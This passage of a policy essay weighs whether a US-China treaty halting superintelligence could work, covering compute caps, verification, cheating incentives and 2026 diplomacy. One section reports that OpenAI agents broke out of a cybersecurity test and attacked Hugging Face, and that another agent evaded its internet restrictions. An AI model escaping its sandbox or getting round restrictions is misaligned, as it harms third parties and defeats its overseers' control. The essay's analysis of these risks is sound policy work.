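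*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) accounts for a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times, compared with the 22,000 that earlier work had estimated for the same period. Over ten years, that averages about 2.25 times a year instead of 2.7. The paper also finds that the gains depend heavily on scale, since the same innovations made very small training runs only about eight times as efficient. A low cap might therefore slow progress by itself, although 10²⁴ FLOP is far above the scale of those small runs.

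Progress in algorithms is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improved efficiency by as much as using about 7.2 times more computing power would have, a gain equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another such invention could weaken a treaty before inspectors noticed, and a design that needed few specialised chips could make limits on those chips useless.

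All these estimates cover years when companies competed to publish, hire and experiment. A halt would probably slow progress by ending the largest experiments and restricting research, but nobody knows by how much. Existing models could counteract that slowdown, because the draft lets people keep using them and Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents are already crucial to AI engineering. Scher and colleagues accept that if AI can do much of the research, a treaty would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. That would require more intrusive inspections.

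The technical body could immediately lower the cap for 30 days, and the council could then make the change permanent. But each cut would require inspectors to find smaller sites. A treaty based on counting chips can therefore delay advanced AI, perhaps for only a few years if research continues at its recent pace, and for longer if the limits on research are effective.

### Is one doubter enough?

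*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that few governments would want to cheat on a treaty, because leaders who understood the danger would fear for their own lives. It says people who expect cheating are imagining a government that sees a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. It concedes that some government might take those odds.

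On the simplest test, whether a halt serves a government's interest depends heavily on how likely it thinks catastrophe is. If it puts the chance at 95 per cent, cheating is in its interest only if winning would be more than 19 times as good as catastrophe would be bad. At 5 per cent, it benefits from keeping the halt only if catastrophe would be more than 19 times as bad as winning would be good. Two equally selfish governments can therefore reach opposite decisions because they read the technical evidence differently.

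Verification also becomes easier when governments expect superintelligence to kill their whole populations. Such a government will tolerate more intrusive inspections, because exposing secrets would harm it less than letting a rival cheat. It also has a reason to share intelligence about suspicious projects.

However, a halt has to hold everywhere, because a single country that doubts it can break it unless others detect and stop the attempt. Suppose 20 countries could build superintelligence in secret, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of a government that would try. The chance that at least one tries is about 33 per cent. If monitoring and threats stop three out of four attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 10 per cent.

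*Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* expects a coalition of major powers to deter skeptical countries, by force if necessary, and cites the American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. But the strikes left Iran's enriched uranium unaccounted for, and an AI model would be easier to hide than uranium. A coalition could still put great pressure on a small country that depends on imported chips, but it would have far less influence over the United States or China.

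Suspicion alone could also end the agreement. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may weigh the risk of a secret project elsewhere against the risk of abandoning the halt and building superintelligence themselves. Better algorithms would make this problem worse, because more countries, and eventually private groups, could afford to try building it.

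## Do Washington and Beijing see a pause as serving their interests?

Neither government has said that a pause would serve its interests. The United States treats advanced AI as a race that it is winning and has to keep winning. China's leaders talk more about keeping AI under human control, but they have not offered to stop developing it. Since September 2026 the two governments have agreed to discuss the dangers and warn each other of serious incidents, which requires them to give up very little.

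### Washington's reasons for racing

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made funding a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first its top annual recommendation, as AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) recounts. The recommendation was not binding, but the Trump administration adopted the same language. In July 2025 it published an AI Action Plan called *Winning the Race*, which promised fewer regulations and faster permits for data centres. The plan also proposed research on controlling AI systems, and chips that could report their location. The administration wanted the chips to help enforce its export controls, but inspectors could also use the location feature to verify a halt.

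On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him. Trump responded the next day that some regulation might be necessary, but that "negative forces" were warning of "things that won't happen" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). On 24 September, before meeting Xi Jinping in Washington, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

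Trump's remarks suggest that he thinks catastrophe is very unlikely and the prize for winning is enormous. In IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026), the commentator Bill O'Reilly says Trump expects that if China gets the technology, it will "weaponize it and dominate the world". A government with these beliefs will race in most of the models. Good inspections could ease the fear of Chinese domination, but they would not give Trump a reason to stop, because he would still see a large prize and hardly any danger.

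Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent makes a different argument in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, calling the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers already use. This objection applies even to a mutual pause, since attackers would keep the models they have. But a pause would also stop them from getting better ones, and defenders could keep using existing AI to find and repair weaknesses.

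On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 and will judge whether they comply, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The companies will have to spend some money and give up some privacy, but none of them has to slow down. In October Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to keep the United States ahead. The administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI, so its promises about SI may not be about superintelligence in the usual sense.

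### Selling chips to a rival

American chip policy has not always matched the talk of a race. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, in return for a share of the revenue. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of export controls as a sign that the United States has not always behaved as if it were racing. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power would be unlikely to sell its main rival the chips to build it.

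Trump's advisers disagree about selling chips to China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours sales, while Bessent is more hawkish. Trump said in November that he wanted to sell only "older chips", but also warned that China would make its own if it could not buy American ones. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build up its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind.

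On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including those for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, defends the earlier, looser policy, arguing that renting abroad drew Chinese customers away from China's own chip makers and gave the United States a possible way to see what those customers were doing. The new rules may slow Chinese companies for now. But if the rules also speed up Chinese chip production, a later agreement will be harder to verify, because inspectors could no longer track nearly all advanced chips through a few companies.

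The United States could offer to relax its controls in return for inspections. So far the two governments have kept these subjects apart. They set up a trade board after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, but it appears to cover only "non-sensitive goods", not AI, advanced chips or Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. In 1922, by contrast, Japan accepted fewer battleships because the same negotiations limited American bases in the Pacific.

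### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China wants to lead in AI. In 2017 its government set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about using AI throughout the economy, with a target of more than 90 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030. A government can pursue both goals without trying to build superintelligence.

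Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues agree that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first, and they see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies still release many of their strongest models for anyone to download, which suggests that they do not see them as decisive weapons.

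Others see the two countries as being in a race. The political scientist Graham Allison calls AI the forefront of "the fiercest Thucydidean rivalry history has ever seen", meaning a contest between a rising power and an established one. Alibaba's roadmap shows that at least one large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). If the accusation is true, China may be trying to stay close to the leaders, or it may simply want good AI cheaply.

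The public evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of what the Chinese government is doing now, but it is less reassuring about the future. Mearsheimer would say that American planners have to consider what China could do with its data centres and engineers in five years, whatever its leaders want today. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if it hears often enough that the United States is racing against it.

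If China has no project to build superintelligence, Beijing should give up little by accepting a ban, which would also protect it from an American superintelligence. But a limit on computing power would also restrict the ordinary AI that China does want. DeepSeek's V3 took roughly three times as much computing power to train as MIRI's draft treaty would allow, so Chinese companies could not train another model like it. A halt would also preserve the American lead in chips, much as a freeze on warheads would preserve the American lead over China in nuclear weapons.

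### What Chinese leaders say about control

For several years, Chinese officials have discussed losing control of AI. In September 2024, a government standards committee published a safety framework that listed the possibility of AI seeking power and trying to take control from humans. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that a driver cannot comfortably press the accelerator without knowing that the brakes work. At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

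The Communist Party has a selfish reason to worry, since an AI system that nobody controlled would threaten its hold on the country. But Ding's comparison to brakes supports developing AI quickly with good safeguards, and no Chinese leader has publicly offered to stop advanced training if the United States does. As long as Trump refuses a slowdown, China can call for safeguards without having to show what it would give up. The same is true of its support for rules on autonomous weapons.

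### What the two governments have agreed

On 16 November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country was known to be planning otherwise. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would follow such a rule, because a weak state that feared a surprise attack might want an automatic response. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system for that purpose.

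The two governments next reached an agreement in September 2026, announcing a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical, although the American one uses Trump's term "Super Intelligence". Within days, however, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

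The governments had promised another exchange in November. Before leaving for China, Bessent said the two sides would use the Shenzhen summit to advance the dialogue, share methods for testing advanced models and set up the incident channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Xi and Trump met there on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person's involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the summit includes this agreement. In China's official account, as reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi proposed more generally that the two countries work together to keep AI under human control.

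Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, without saying what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. He had rejected such cooperation seven weeks earlier.

| Step | What it costs the United States | What it costs China | How the other side can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Almost nothing, since this was already its policy | Almost nothing, since few of its warheads are ready to launch | It cannot |
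| Incident channel, 2026 | Admitting failures at American companies | Admitting failures that the government might prefer to hide | Only when it detects the incident itself |
| Sharing methods for testing models | Some help for a rival that is behind | Some information about how it judges its own models | By comparing what each side presents |
| Humans involved in major military operations, 2026 | Slower decisions in war | The same, and its army wants AI in order to decide faster | No method announced |
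| Joint guardrails, promised in 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The military agreement could involve the biggest sacrifice of these steps, because an army that waits for a person may lose to one that does not. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the two governments have not explained which operations count as major, how much a person must do or how anyone would monitor compliance. A commander who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds might satisfy the agreement. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition, in which "we must stay ahead" (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*).

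In Kydd's theory, a gesture builds trust only if an untrustworthy state would be less willing to make it. A government that planned to build superintelligence in secret could easily accept every step in the table so far, so these steps reveal little about either side's intentions. The incident channel is still useful, because if AI agents escaped from a Chinese company and broke into an American power grid, a quick call could help persuade Washington that Beijing had not ordered an attack.

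### Did the warnings of 2026 change policy?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a moratorium more attractive to them. Roussel cites the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures. He also cites the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes that several governments then founded.

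The trend has been less steady than the paper suggests. The leading companies did not pause in 2023, and Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company within months. Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results, which the paper also counts as progress, lasted until Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

More direct evidence of danger came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisation METR found that about 700 agents took part. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. It makes loss of control harder to dismiss as science fiction, though it does not show that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable, since people discovered and contained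 the attack.

OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. In September it announced a broader pause after another agent got around its internet restrictions. These pauses show that a leading company can stop work when it thinks its safeguards are inadequate. They are much weaker evidence about a moratorium between states, because OpenAI could decide for itself when to resume and did not need to check what a Chinese rival was doing.

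In November, Amodei published a second part to his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and restrictions on advanced models that fail safety requirements. He wants the burden to fall mainly on the companies with the most advanced models, including his own, although a leading company might profit from rules that hold back its competitors.

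After the Shenzhen summit, Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", a modest shift from September. The warnings may have contributed, and KJZZ notes that he was also under pressure over technology outages that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. But talks on AI had begun earlier, with a first formal meeting between American and Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024. A centre at Fudan University (2026) was already calling the prospects for cooperation promising after the Beijing summit in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. American policy on slowing down has not changed. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump still opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

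### Whose interests count?

The models treat each state as a single decision-maker that weighs its survival against the prize for winning the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* acknowledges that this is a simplification, because politicians also play "nested games" at home. An American president's party faces an election every four years and may choose a policy that helps it win, even if another would be better for the country over thirty years.

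Suppose a pause would cost the economy 2 units during a president's term and avoid an expected loss of 5 units afterwards, for a net gain of 3. A president who gives later losses only 30 per cent of the weight of present ones would value the benefit at 1.5, less than the cost of 2, and refuse. He might refuse even if he fully accepted the scientists' estimate of the danger.

The immediate cost of a halt could be large. Random Lengths News' *Whoever Wins AI* (2026), a strongly critical opinion piece, cites estimates that AI accounts for about half of the S&P 500 share index's growth in 2026. It argues that Trump is tough on China only when this does not threaten the AI economy. Trump has said he will not accept regulation that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

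Voters may instead push for restraint. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in late September, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 67 per cent disapproved of how Trump was handling it. In the November midterm elections, voters from both parties showed opposition to unlimited growth in data centres. But many of them object to noise and pollution and may have no view on superintelligence. The election cycle can therefore favour either restraint or racing, depending on what voters notice.

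The political scientist Jack Snyder argued in *Myths of Empire* (1991) that domestic politics can also distort policy because groups that profit from expansion exaggerate foreign threats, which often leads great powers to expand too far. Eventually some leaders come to believe the exaggerations. The groups are small and well organised, often know more about the subject than the public does, and trade favours with each other. In Germany before 1914, landowners backed the navy that industrialists wanted, and industrialists backed tariffs on imported grain.

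Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance in the technology industry's lobbying on China. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, for example, has called for policies that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Jacob Helberg, a member of the 2024 commission, said publicly that China was racing towards AGI. He was also an adviser to the head of Palantir, which sells software to the American military. These commercial ties don't prove that either man was insincere or wrong about China, but they do mean that a government should look for evidence from people with no financial stake in the matter.

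Companies in the industry want different things, though. Amodei and Altman have called for a slower pace, and Nvidia has wanted to sell China chips that anyone committed to the race would withhold. Even the restrictions of 16 November may have had as much to do with politics in Washington as with any calculation about superintelligence, since they came during a scandal over spying allegations connected with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

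Much less is known about such disputes in China. Its leaders do not face competitive elections and can overrule a company more easily than Trump can. But they depend on economic growth, and local governments and companies have their own reasons to build data centres. A small group of leaders who rarely hear criticism may misjudge the danger for years without anyone outside noticing.

Many realists would reply that domestic politics matters less in the long run, because states that pursue foolish policies lose power and others learn from their mistakes. Germany and Japan did change course after 1945. But states can learn this way only if they survive the mistake, and loss of control over a superintelligence might destroy them all.

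Some American politicians want to go further than Trump. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, on the danger of losing control of AI. Wang also helped write the MAIM proposal. An act of Congress would not bind Chinese companies, so without an agreement with Beijing the United States would be holding back alone.
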